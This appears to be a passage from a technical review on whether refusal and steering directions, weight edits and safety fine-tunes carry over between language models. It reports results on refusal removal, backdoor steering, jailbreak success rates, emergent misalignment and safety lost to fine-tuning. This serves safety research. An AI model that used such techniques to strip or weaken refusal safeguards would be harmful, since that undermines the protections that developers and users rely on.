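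Copying a vector between models without a map has failed, as the rotation argument predicts. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same width, so Huang and colleagues could add one model's vectors directly to the other. The refusal vector should have raised the probability of the refusing answer, but it lowered it from 74% to 45% in Llama-2 and from 77% to 49% in Llama-3.1. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues likewise found that a refusal vector copied from a masked diffusion model had no effect in Llama.

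On questions about whether an AI should coordinate with other AIs, Qwen2 gave the target answer a probability of 9% without steering, 11% with its native vector, and about 50% with vectors carried through maps filled with random numbers. The randomly mapped vectors probably made the model's choice close to arbitrary, which can be mistaken for a successful transfer when the starting probability is low. Testing the model on ordinary tasks would reveal the damage.

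A transfer can also fail by producing only a small gain. Agarwal (2026) reported a win rate of 71.0% for transferred steering, 5.3 points above the baseline of 65.7%. If the two rates came from separate samples, each sample would need about 590 comparisons for a gap of this size to exceed the 95% margin of sampling error. In Syed's study of emergent misalignment, the gains were large, but random vectors produced similar gains.

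The table collects the transfers with enough detail to compare.

| Study | Models and behaviour | How the direction moved | Outcome | Controls | Diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oozeer and colleagues | Llama 1B → 3B, Qwen 0.5B → 1.5B; backdoor | Autoencoder or linear map, fitted on backdoor data | Worked on 96% of the prompts that native steering fixed | Averaged activations, for the map only | Map's prediction error |
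| Huang and colleagues | Three models of 7 to 8B; harmfulness | Linear map, fitted on the same or another concept | Recovery of 99% or 53% | Random maps, for other concepts | Not measured |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama-2 and Llama-3.1; seven behaviours | Copied | Answers near 50% | Random maps | Not measured |
| Bello and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B and 9B; removing refusal | Linear map, general text and chat | About equal to native | No steering | Not measured |
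| Chen and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B and 9B; language of the reply | Linear map, web text | Near native or near zero, depending on language | No steering | Next-token loss through the map |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Llama, Qwen and Gemma, 8 to 12B; truthfulness and sentiment | Ridge map, neutral text | 44% to 93% of the native effect | Equal side effect; wrong transfer rule | Not measured |
| Bonás and colleagues | Three pairs, up to 70B; unsafe tool calls | Ridge map, harmless tool use | From far below to far above native | Random, shuffled labels, any tool call | Share kept; map's prediction error |
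| Kim and Han | Four families → Mistral-7B; refusal | Anchor coordinates | 22-point swing, against 31 for native | Random | Similarity of directions |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 110 pairs, up to 72B; adding refusal | Ridge map, with or without task prompts | Recovery of 102% or 54% | Random source direction | Coverage, map KL and CKA |
| Syed | Four models of 1 to 3B; emergent misalignment | Ridge map | Large effects in six pairs, none specific | Random, orthogonal, wrong layer or model | Reading accuracy |

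Most of these rows show some effect, so a diagnostic that always predicted one would usually be right. A useful diagnostic would also identify the weak transfers in advance, but there are few of those to test it on, probably in part because researchers are less likely to publish failures.

### Describing a direction by its similarity to anchors

Kim and Han appear to have found a diagnostic that does pick out a difficult target. They run 300 reference prompts, called *anchors*, through every model and describe each direction by its similarity to each anchor's activation, rather than fitting a map. Every direction is then described by 300 numbers, so directions from models of different widths can be compared.

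Let the rows of $A_S$ hold the source's activations on the anchors, each with the average subtracted and then scaled to length 1. Let $A_T$ hold the same for the target. The anchor coordinates of a source direction $r$ are $u = rA_S^{\top}$. To steer the target, they add up its anchor activations, weighted by these coordinates:

$$\hat{r} = uA_T = rA_S^{\top}A_T.$$

When there are several source models, the method averages the coordinates first. It needs no labels for the target model, and detection worked almost as well with 75 anchors as with 300.

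The anchor formula is a limiting case of ridge regression. As the penalty $\lambda$ grows, the ridge map $(X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$ approaches $X^{\top}Y/\lambda$, which is the anchor formula apart from the overall length. Carrying a direction through anchors therefore gives a component with 100 times the variation 100 times the weight.

Kim and Han compared directions for ten behaviours across five families. The average similarity was 0.79 among four of them but 0.19 between those four and Gemma. They had chosen a layer in each model to make the families as similar as possible, which inflates the 0.79 but makes Gemma's low score more striking. They also trained a classifier on the source models' anchor coordinates to detect which of the ten behaviours a prompt involved, then applied it to a family it had not seen. Average accuracy was 0.83 for the four similar families and 0.16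 for Gemma; guessing would give 0.10.

This apparently successful forecast amounts to a single comparison, because only one of the five families is an outlier. A more demanding test is whether similarity predicts which behaviours carry over to Gemma. The table shows five of the ten behaviours.

| Behaviour | Average similarity of Gemma's direction to the other four | Share of prompts the classifier recognised | AUC for telling positive from negative examples |
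|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.62 | 1% | 0.97 |
| Refusal | 0.27 | 87% | 0.80 |
| Toxicity | 0.22 | 0% | 0.93 |
| Scientific reasoning | −0.08 | 56% | 0.56 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.12 | 0% | 0.83 |

Across all ten behaviours, similarity has a rank correlation of −0.11 with the share recognised and 0.31 with AUC. With only ten points, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

The score of 0.16 probably also overstates how much information was lost. Nearly all the correct classifications were for refusal and scientific reasoning, and six of the other behaviours scored 1% or less. The classifier seems to have assigned Gemma's prompts to only a few categories, much as a probe flags too many prompts when all its scores shift. When Kim and Han used a separate classifier for each behaviour, the average AUC was 0.74 for Gemma, compared with 0.95 for the other families.

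Another limitation of similarity is that it is the same in both directions. With Gemma as the only source and Mistral as the target, the average AUC was 0.92, close to the 0.94 to 0.95 from each of the other sources. With Gemma as the target and the other four families as sources, it was 0.74. No symmetric score can forecast both results. Choosing layers by similarity didn't help detection either. The chosen layers gave an average ten-way accuracy of 0.70 across the five families, compared with 0.74 from using five eighths of the depth in every model.

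The steering results cannot settle whether similarity predicts steering transfer, because the detailed ones cover only Mistral, one of the similar families. On one set of refusal prompts, the refusal rate changed by 22 percentage points between the most negative and most positive strengths of the carried direction, compared with 31 for the native direction and 3 for a random one. On a second set, the rate rose from 33% without steering to 65% with the carried direction, 54% with the native one and 47% with the random one, so the random direction produced two thirds of the native direction's gain. The rate can overstate refusals, because it counts every output that a safety classifier accepts, including harmless or garbled answers. The anchors also covered refusal well, since 80 of the 300 came from safety benchmarks.

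### Low similarity in a good target

Other studies have found Gemma models to be good targets. Gemma-2-9B was the outlier in anchor coordinates, but in the 110-pair study it and every other refusal target averaged at least 97% recovery when the map's data included task prompts. With the ordinary map, Gemma-2-2B had the highest average recovery of any target. Sadeghi and Becker also transferred probes to a newer Gemma model with little loss, using only neutral text.

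A small example shows how both findings can be true. The anchors are the four prompts used earlier to illustrate CKA. Their source activations are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), where the first coordinate records the topic and the second records harm. The source's refusal direction is (0.2, 3). The target is identical except that it records the topic ten times as strongly, so its anchor activations are (30, 1), (30, −1), (−30, 1) and (−30, −1), and its native refusal direction is (2, 3). The anchor activations within each model have equal lengths, so scaling them to length 1 does not change the comparison.

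The inner products of each direction with its model's anchors are

- source: 3.6, −2.4, 2.4, −3.6
- target: 63, 57, −57, −63

The cosine similarity between these two lists is only 0.24, because the topic dominates the target's numbers. The models still contain the same information, and a least-squares map would take (0.2, 3) to exactly (2, 3), the native direction. The anchor method gives (72, 12), which is 47° away from it. Low similarity predicts trouble for both methods, but in this example only the anchor method is inaccurate.

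The same contrast can arise with other changes to the target's coordinates. Suppose an invertible matrix $B$ changes them, so that $Y$ becomes $YB$, and the target's later layers undo the change before using the activations. The target then behaves exactly as before. The ridge map becomes $WB$, so the carried direction changes in the same way as the native one, and its effect on behaviour stays the same if the penalty and dose are unchanged. The anchor similarity can still fall, as it did from 1 to 0.24 when the topic coordinate grew. Changing the source's coordinates can change the carried direction's effect, because it alters which components the ridge penalty shrinks.

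Uneven stretching might explain Gemma's low similarity, but a difference in overall scale cannot, because Kim and Han scaled every anchor to the same length. A team could test the stretching explanation by carrying a refusal direction into Gemma-2-9B through a ridge map with good coverage and comparing it with the native refusal direction. Close agreement would mean that the low anchor similarity came from the coordinates.

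Among the other diagnostics, CKA changes when one axis stretches more than another, and coverage changes with the source's coordinates, but map KL does not depend on how the target arranges its activations. A team that plans to use anchors can reasonably treat low anchor similarity as a warning, but if it can fit a ridge map on suitable prompts, it should try that before ruling out the target.

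## Forecasting whether a weight edit will carry over

A steering direction is a single vector, so a team can map it to a new model. A weight edit also has to fit the matrix it changes. In a rank-one edit, which adds $uv^{\top}$ to a matrix, $v$ determines which inputs trigger the edit, like a probe, and $u$ is the direction the edit adds to the matrix's output, like a steering direction. The edit carries over only if both vectors suit the new model.

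### Writing a behaviour into the weights

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, strengthen refusal permanently with *rank-one safety injection*. They compute a refusal direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and scale it to length 1, which gives $\hat{s}$. They then change every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^{\top},$$

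where $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$. For an input $h$, the edit adds $\alpha(\bar{w}^{\top}h)\,\hat{s}$. Because $\bar{w}$ is the average row, $\bar{w}^{\top}h$ is simply the average coordinate of the original output $Wh$. The push towards refusal grows with that average and reverses when it is negative.

The recipe's effect therefore depends on the model's coordinates. If $\alpha = 1$ and the original output is (1, 3), the average is 2 and the edit adds $2\hat{s}$. In the copy of the model rotated by a quarter turn, the same output is (−3, 1), which averages −1, so the edit pushes away from refusal. The two models behaved identically before the edit, but the same recipe at the same strength has opposite effects on this input.

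### Writing a fact into the weights

Factual edits change one association, such as the city where a landmark stands. Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known methods, ROME in 2022 and MEMIT soon after. Both treat an MLP matrix as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key $k$ is the matrix's input at the end of the subject's name. ROME searches for an output $z$ that makes the model give the new answer, then changes $W$ so that $k$ produces $z$ while outputs on ordinary text change as little as possible:

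$$W' = W + \frac{(z - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}.$$

The matrix $C$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text. Suppose $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, $k = (2, 1)$, and the output has to change by (0, 2). Then $C^{-1}k = (0.5, 1)$ and the denominator, $k^{\top}C^{-1}k$, is 2. The edit makes the full change to the output for the key (2, 1) but doesn't change the output for (2, −1), because it gives less weight to the first coordinate, which is usually larger.

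MEMIT writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. With the keys as the columns of $K$ and the required output changes as the columns of $R$, the change is

$$\Delta = RK^{\top}(\lambda C + KK^{\top})^{-1},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ protects existing knowledge more.

### What a team can reuse

The keys, the values and $C$ are specific to one model, so a team that moves a factual edit to a new model has to recompute them. It reuses the fact, the procedure and perhaps the choice of layer. With safety injection, the team can reuse the prompts and the procedure, or copy $\hat{s}$ if the two models have the same width.

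Copying the finished weight change rarely works. A team cannot add a 2,048 × 8,192 change to a 4,096 × 14,336 matrix. Padding the change with zeros makes the sizes match, but the two models' coordinates still don't correspond. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) tested padding on image models, and average accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points. Between two image models of identical shape but different pretraining, adding the change directly raised accuracy by 0.3 points, while fine-tuning the target raised it by 32.

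### Safety injection on new models

Rerunning the procedure has worked well so far. Abu Shairah and colleagues applied it to nine chat models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Yi families, and every model then refused more of the 550 harmful instructions in the test. Yi-6B's refusal rate rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, and Llama-3.2-1B's from 79.5% to 92.7%. The largest side effect was in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where compliance with harmless instructions fell from 98.6% to 91.4%.

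The procedure can backfire when the target has no clear refusal direction. The researchers also edited four Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. The researchers built the refusal direction once from plain prompts and once from prompts with a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests. They removed that system prompt before testing.

| Dolphin model | Harmful requests refused, no edit | Edit built from plain prompts | Edit built with the safety prompt |
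|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.5% | 18.4% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.0% | 33.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8% | 88.9% | 100.0% |
| Mistral-24B | 64.4% | 47.8% | 92.0% |

In the Qwen model, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped heavily without the safety prompt and separated with it. The separation score $d'$ would probably have indicated a risk that the edit would not carry over, but it would not have predicted all of the edit's effects. The edit lowered plain refusals, but it also cut the success rate of one set of jailbreak prompts from 90.3% to 52.7%.

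Abu Shairah and colleagues tested a copied vector on one pair of models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, which have the same width. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Target | Attack set | No edit | Own vector | Copied vector | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | WildJailbreak | 81.2% | 43.9% | 34.5% | 125% |
| 14B | DAN | 32.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 100% |
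| 14B | HarmBench | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 113% |
| 32B | WildJailbreak | 83.3% | 72.6% | 76.9% | 60% |
| 32B | DAN | 42.0% | 21.7% | 28.7% | 66% |
| 32B | HarmBench | 18.4% | 12.2% | 12.5% | 95% |

The copied vector hardly changed general ability. Average accuracy on six benchmarks went from 74.6% to 74.2% in the 14B model and from 73.9% to 74.0% in the 32B model.

This success is surprising because the rotation argument gives no reason to expect an unmapped vector to work, and vectors copied between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had failed. The two Qwen models may share more of their coordinates than most pairs do, or perhaps almost any change of this form makes them more cautious. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it included no random vector as a control and no check of whether the copied vector made the models refuse harmless requests. Comparing the two models' vectors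 by cosine similarity would be an easy first step.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

The best-known attempt to predict the success of an edit comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* Meng and colleagues had chosen ROME's layer with *causal tracing*, which estimates where a model holds a fact. Researchers run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", then run it again with noise added to the subject's name, so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". During the noisy run they restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

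$$T = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

Hase and colleagues found that the tracing effect $T$ barely improves predictions of edit success once the layer is known. If a large $T$ marks where a model stores a fact, editing there should work best. They tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already knew, using ROME to edit each fact at nine layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and success was slightly negative (−0.13).

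ROME's average score exceeded 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there may have been little left for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing did best on an artificial task that they designed to resemble it.

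Later work has mostly supported these findings, but *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) found that a layer chosen by average tracing effect is a better place to edit than a random one. Tracing is therefore somewhat useful for choosing one layer for a whole model, even if it doesn't predict which facts will be easy to edit there.

Datta and colleagues also edited every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B in turn. Editing a single well-chosen layer usually worked nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each fact, but the position of that layer differed between models. They conclude that the best layer depends on the model and hardly on the data. The claim about the data needs some care, because across five datasets the best layer ranged from 15 to 19 in GPT-2 XL, but from 4 to 19 in Llama-2-7B and from 13 to 35 in Gemma-3-12B. Many layers performed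 almost equally well, which explains why the best layer can vary so much between datasets with little loss in performance.

They also proposed a score that finds a good layer without making any edits. For each layer $L$, they compute the gradient of the model's loss on the old fact and on the new one, then add up the inner products over a small set of facts:

$$\phi_L = \sum_i \nabla_L \ell(\text{old}_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_L \ell(\text{new}_i).$$

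The layer with the highest score is the one to edit. Choosing a layer this way was 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer. On one dataset, editing the chosen layer rather than random layers raised editing accuracy from 85% to 99% in GPT-2 XL and from 82% to 95% in Gemma-3-12B. In Llama-2-7B, where almost any layer works, accuracy rose only from 95.8% to 96.3%.

Their mathematical justification is weaker than these results. They show that a high $\phi_L$ guarantees that a small weight change can install the new fact. But the size of the smallest such change depends only on the gradient for the new fact. If size is what matters, choosing layers by that gradient alone should work better than choosing them by $\phi_L$, but in their tests it worked worse. The score also ranks layers only within one model, so a team can't use it to predict whether a new model will be easier to edit than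 the old one.

Whether an edit's location matters can depend on how well researchers optimise the edit. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make Alpaca-7B more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. When they used a simple difference of means, heads chosen by probes worked far better than random ones. When they trained the best possible rank-one change instead, random heads often did just as well, and nearly matched fine-tuning that was not limited to a few heads. Changing a single head was also enough for five of the 24 heads they tried at random, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. A probe may therefore help predict where a simple edit will work, but not where a trained one will.

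### The same editor in different families

In *ALOE*, Li, Xu and Xu (2026) used several editing methods to write between 839 and 1,301 facts into each of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. ROME and MEMIT almost completely failed in both Llama models but worked in Qwen3-8B. On the CounterFact dataset, MEMIT produced the new answer for 6% of edited facts in Llama-2-7B and 86% in Qwen3-8B. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar failure in Llama-3.1-8B, where MEMIT scored no higher than 0.044 on any measure.

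An edit that works can still damage the model. ROME produced 98% of the new answers in Qwen3-8B, but its score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was 0.20 or lower, where 1 is perfect. AlphaEdit, a newer method that restricts changes to directions that existing knowledge does not use, did much more damage in Llama-3.1-8B than in Llama-2-7B. On CounterFact, it wrote 98% of facts into Llama-3.1-8B with a score of 0.33 for unrelated answers, compared with 82% and 0.84 in Llama-2-7B. A forecast that an edit will work therefore has to specify whether it means that the model will give the new answers, that unrelated answers will stay the same, or both.

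The failures don't prove that Llama models are hard to edit, because Li and colleagues used published settings where they could, and those may suit some models better than others. The number of edits also matters. When Datta and colleagues measured edits separately, a stabilised version of ROME reached 99.95% on CounterFact in Llama-2-7B, though under a more lenient scoring rule. A trial with a few facts could therefore look excellent in a model that collapses after 800 edits.

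Li and colleagues' method learns $v$ and $u$ separately, and their results show how a quick check can mislead. The learned $v$ distinguished prompts that should trigger an edit from similar ones that should not, with an AUC above 0.99 in all four models they tried. But the finished edits were more accurate in some models than in others, so, as with probes and steering, recognising the right input does not guarantee the right output.

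### Moving a weight change through activations

Rinaldi and colleagues offer an alternative to recomputing an edit. They start with a *task vector*, the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning, and convert it for the target one matrix at a time. They run the same inputs through both models and record what enters and leaves each matrix. Procrustes alignment then gives one map for the inputs, $T_{\text{in}}$, and one for the outputs, $T_{\text{out}}$. These are rotations, or their equivalent when the widths differ. If $\tau_A$ is the source's weight change, the target's is

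$$\tau_B = T_{\text{out}}^{\top}\,\tau_A\,T_{\text{in}}.$$

From right to left, $T_{\text{in}}$ converts the target's input to the source's coordinates, $\tau_A$ computes the change, and $T_{\text{out}}^{\top}$ converts that change to the target's coordinates.

Suppose the source model's edit adds (1, 0) times the input's second coordinate, so the input (5, 2) gains (2, 0). In a target model whose coordinates are rotated a quarter turn, the same input is (−2, 5). The converted edit adds (0, 1) times the negative of the first coordinate, which gives (0, 2). This is (2, 0) after the same quarter turn.

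Moving a weight change from one image model to a wider one raised average accuracy on eight tasks from 58.8% to 69.5%, using 1,600 images for alignment. Fine-tuning the wider model reached 90.4%, so the transferred change recovered 34% of the gain from fine-tuning. With at most 160 images, the converted change raised accuracy by up to 7.9 points, while a random change sent through the same maps raised it by at most 0.4, so the effect depends on the content of the change.

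The evidence for language models is thinner. Rinaldi and colleagues moved weight changes from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large and trained a new linear classifier on top. Accuracy on five tasks about whether one text follows from another rose from 81.9% to 85.8%, compared with 87.9% for full fine-tuning. This test had no random control, and none of their experiments involved refusal or any other safety behaviour.

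Unrestricted linear maps reached only about 4.5% accuracy on the image tasks. This is weak evidence against the ridge maps used for steering, because the unrestricted maps had no penalty to keep them small. They also ran from source to target on both sides of the edit, although $v$ needs the probe rule. For rotations, the probe rule gives the same result, which may partly explain why rotations worked better.

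Alignment raised the similarity between the two models' activations more than fourfold on average. Rinaldi and colleagues did not test whether the best-aligned tasks or models also had the highest recovery, so we can't yet use this similarity to forecast recovery.

### When the same model is updated

An update usually leaves the shape of the weights unchanged, so a team can try keeping the edit or applying it again. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested how safety injection interacts with LoRA fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning alone reduced refusals of harmful requests from 99.8% to 82.7%. Editing the model before fine-tuning kept refusals at 98.6%, but editing it afterwards restored them to only 85.5%. A team that receives an already fine-tuned release can only edit it afterwards, which was the less effective order. The test covered one model and one dataset,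 and other researchers have seen a steered behaviour disappear under fine-tuning while the edit stayed in the weights.

Copying whole matrices between model versions can sometimes work too. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, copied selected matrices from Phi-3-mini into the newer Phi-3.5-mini, which did worse than the older model on mathematics when answers were limited to 128 tokens. The newer model's accuracy rose from 16% to 26%, compared with 30% for the older model. The test had 50 problems, so the gain was five more correct answers, from 8 to 13. This was the best result from five choices of how many matrices to copy. Their compatibility check requires matching names and shapes. Every pair of models they used passed, so the check could not have predicted which transfers would work.

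### Making a forecast without a tested diagnostic

None of these studies predicted whether an edit would work in a new model and then checked the prediction. For now, the best approach is to start from how often the same procedure has worked in other models, then try it on the target model. When testing factual edits, the team should write as many facts as it will eventually need and also ask the model unrelated questions.

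For safety injection, the team can first run two checks that take less work. It can compute $d'$ for harmful and harmless prompts, which might have caught the Dolphin failures. It can also record $\bar{w}^{\top}h$ at each edited matrix to see whether the edit would push towards refusal on harmful prompts and stay small on harmless ones. Later layers could still change the result, and both checks need testing across many models before a team relies on them.

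## Forecasting the effect of a safety fine-tune on another model

To forecast the effect of rerunning a safety fine-tune on a new model, a team has to predict how the model will learn, as well as examine what its activations contain now, because it is training the model again rather than mapping a direction or converting an edit. The model's starting state can be a poor guide to the result. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes how training on a harmless task can begin with weight changes that don't affect safety and then shift towards changes that do, because of the curvature of the training loss. In that case, a team that examined only the starting model and the first update would forecast no harm.

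It can also be unclear what counts as the same training. *ReSI* (2026), which trains models for safety in repeated rounds, lists a different recipe for each model. Its Qwen model got supervised training on 18,579 examples and reinforcement learning on 2,244, then a smaller round of both. The Ministral model had no supervised training in its second round, and the DeepSeek model went through three rounds of 8,400 examples. A forecast should therefore specify whether the team may adjust the recipe for the new model.

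### Why equal scores are not enough

The simplest forecast uses the new model's current test scores. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, prove a limit on how well this can work. Suppose two checkpoints (saved states of a model) each refuse 80% of dangerous requests, and the same training raises one to 95% and the other to 83%. A forecaster who knows only the score has to predict the same gain for both. The best compromise is 9 points, which is wrong by 6 points each time. In general, if the checkpoints share the score $c$ and respond to the training by $r$ and $r'$, any forecast $f(c)$ satisfies

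$$\max\{\|f(c) - r\|,\ \|f(c) - r'\|\} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\|r - r'\|.$$

This follows from the triangle inequality, since the two errors must add up to at least the gap between $r$ and $r'$. The same argument applies to any other measurement that has the same value for both checkpoints, including CKA and $d'$.

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found that real checkpoints with equal scores respond differently, which the proof doesn't show. They trained models to be safe for varying numbers of steps, then trained the safety away again. From each run they picked the checkpoint whose safety score was closest to the original level, and repeated the safety training. Models that had received more safety training the first time relearned safety faster, although their scores at the restart were about the same. They found the same pattern when they trained models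 towards misaligned answers or positive film reviews.

In a related experiment, models trained on less varied safety data lost their safety faster under later fine-tuning, even when the models being compared started with equal safety scores. A new model that refuses as often as the old one may therefore respond differently to the team's fine-tune, because its developer used different data to reach that refusal rate.

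### Scoring the training data

One way to forecast the effect of a fine-tune is to measure how the model represents the training examples before any training. Chen, Arditi and colleagues did this in 2025 with *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can build a persona vector automatically from a written description of the trait, by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on responses that show the trait and on responses that don't.

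To score a dataset, they compare each training answer $y_i$ with the answer $\hat{y}_i$ that the model itself gives to the same prompt $x_i$. If $v$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1, the score is

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, \hat{y}_i)\big)\cdot v.$$

Datasets with a higher $P$ shifted the trait further when Chen, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned on them.

Suppose $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, a training answer has the activation (5, 5), and the model's own answer has (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and its projection onto $v$ is 5. If a second model already answers like the training data, its difference would be near zero, so we would forecast that the same dataset will hardly change it. This dependence on the model's own answers is useful when a team reruns a recipe. But the team needs a persona vector extracted from the new model itself, and a score of 5 may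 not mean the same thing in both models, because typical activation lengths differ. To forecast behaviour from $P$, the team would have to fit the relationship between the two on earlier fine-tunes of the new model, or assume that the relationship carries over from the old one.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the training prompts to forecast which other prompts a fine-tune would affect. Before training six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on four datasets of insecure code or bad advice, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average activation of the training prompts. After training, the models gave more malicious answers to the prompts that had been closer. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for answers given before training.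 These correlations were strengthened by grouping up to 20 prompts before computing them and by reporting the best layer. For individual questions, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activations recorded before training explained 20% to 50% of the variance in alignment scores afterwards.

Li and colleagues' other results are a reason not to rely on a single trait direction. In an Olmo model, the misalignment directions produced by bad medical advice and by risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on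 average. Projecting onto one persona vector could miss such differences if the training moves the model in another direction.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, do not choose a trait in advance. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. They first estimate which features training will change by putting a few training examples in the prompt, without training the model, and recording which features change most. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57 of the 100 features that changed most with prompting were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning on mathematics.

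The second step measures how much a new subject depends on those features. Let $D$ be the set of features identified in the first step, and $h_j(x)$ the activity of feature $j$ on a question $x$. One version of the score adds worked examples $e$ from the new subject to the prompt and measures the change:

$$S = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sum_{j \in D}\big(h_j(e, x) - h_j(x)\big)^2.$$

The fine-tune should strongly affect a subject with a high $S$. Because $S$ is a sum of squares, it indicates the size of the effect but not whether the effect is an improvement or a loss.

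The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 817 mathematics problems and measured how accuracy changed in each of the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. These changes had a correlation above 0.7 with the score in all three models. With 14 data points, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.7 runs from about 0.27 to 0.90.

Both methods use the planned training data, whereas LEEP and LogME score labelled examples of the task. But persona projection compares datasets and the autoencoder score compares subjects, both within one model, so neither result shows that the score can rank models by how they will respond to the same data. The autoencoder score is especially hard to compare between models, because each model needs its own autoencoder with its own features. A team can still use either method within the new model to choose between candidate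 safety datasets or to identify the topics that need the most testing.

### Short trial trainings

Liu and colleagues tested their forecaster on model families that they had not used to fit it. They trained each checkpoint on four made-up tasks, such as rewriting symbols and adding up tables, using 32 examples and eight training steps per task and starting from the same saved state each time. After each task, they measured the change in five abilities: mathematics, code, science, reading and general text. This gave 20 numbers that describe how the checkpoint responds to training.

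The aim is to predict what happens to the same five abilities when the model trains briefly on real questions in mathematics, code, science or reading. Liu and colleagues try two ways of using the trials. The *direct* forecast fits a ridge regression from the 20 numbers to the response. The *mixture* forecast treats the real training as a weighted combination of the trials. If $R$ holds the trial results, with one column per trial, the predicted response is

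$$\hat{r} = Ra,$$

where the four weights in $a$ come from other model families.

Suppose that in the old families, mathematics training acted like half of the first trial plus all of the second. If those trials raise the new model's mathematics score by 0.04 and 0.02, the forecast increase is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.04. The method assumes that the weights, here 0.5 and 1, are the same in every family, and uses the trials to measure how strongly the new model responds.

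Liu and colleagues developed both forecasts on a Qwen, a Mistral and an OLMo model, then tested them on GLM-4-9B and Granite-3.1-8B. For each test model, they fixed all the predictions before running the real training. The table gives the error in the predicted changes (lower is better) and the accuracy in predicting whether an ability would rise or fall (guessing gives 0.5).

| Forecast based on | Error, GLM | Error, Granite | Rise or fall, GLM | Rise or fall, Granite |
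|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current abilities | 1.34 | 1.17 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Average of the earlier families at the same stage | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Trials, direct | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Trials, mixture | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the comparison with current abilities, in which the trials cut the squared error by 71% to 78%. That baseline is weak, since averaging the responses of the earlier families already does much better. Compared with that average, the direct forecast cut the squared error by 43% on GLM and 38% on Granite. In development, the direct forecast had almost no advantage over the average of the other families, with an error of 7.77 compared with 7.90. Using current abilities gave an error of 9.99.

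For science training on GLM, the mixture forecast predicted the wrong direction in every case where the change was large enough to judge. Noise was not the cause, because Liu and colleagues repeated the training four more times from each of the 27 GLM checkpoints and the sign of the change in science ability never varied. The weights for science had been unstable even among the three development families. The direct forecast, which doesn't assume shared weights, predicted all of these directions correctly.

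They responded by using only the development families to choose a forecast for each subject. They chose the mixture for mathematics and reading, and the direct forecast for code and science. On Granite, this combination had an error of 0.55, about the same as using the direct forecast for every subject. A later check across all five families rejected the assumption of identical weights for code, science and reading.

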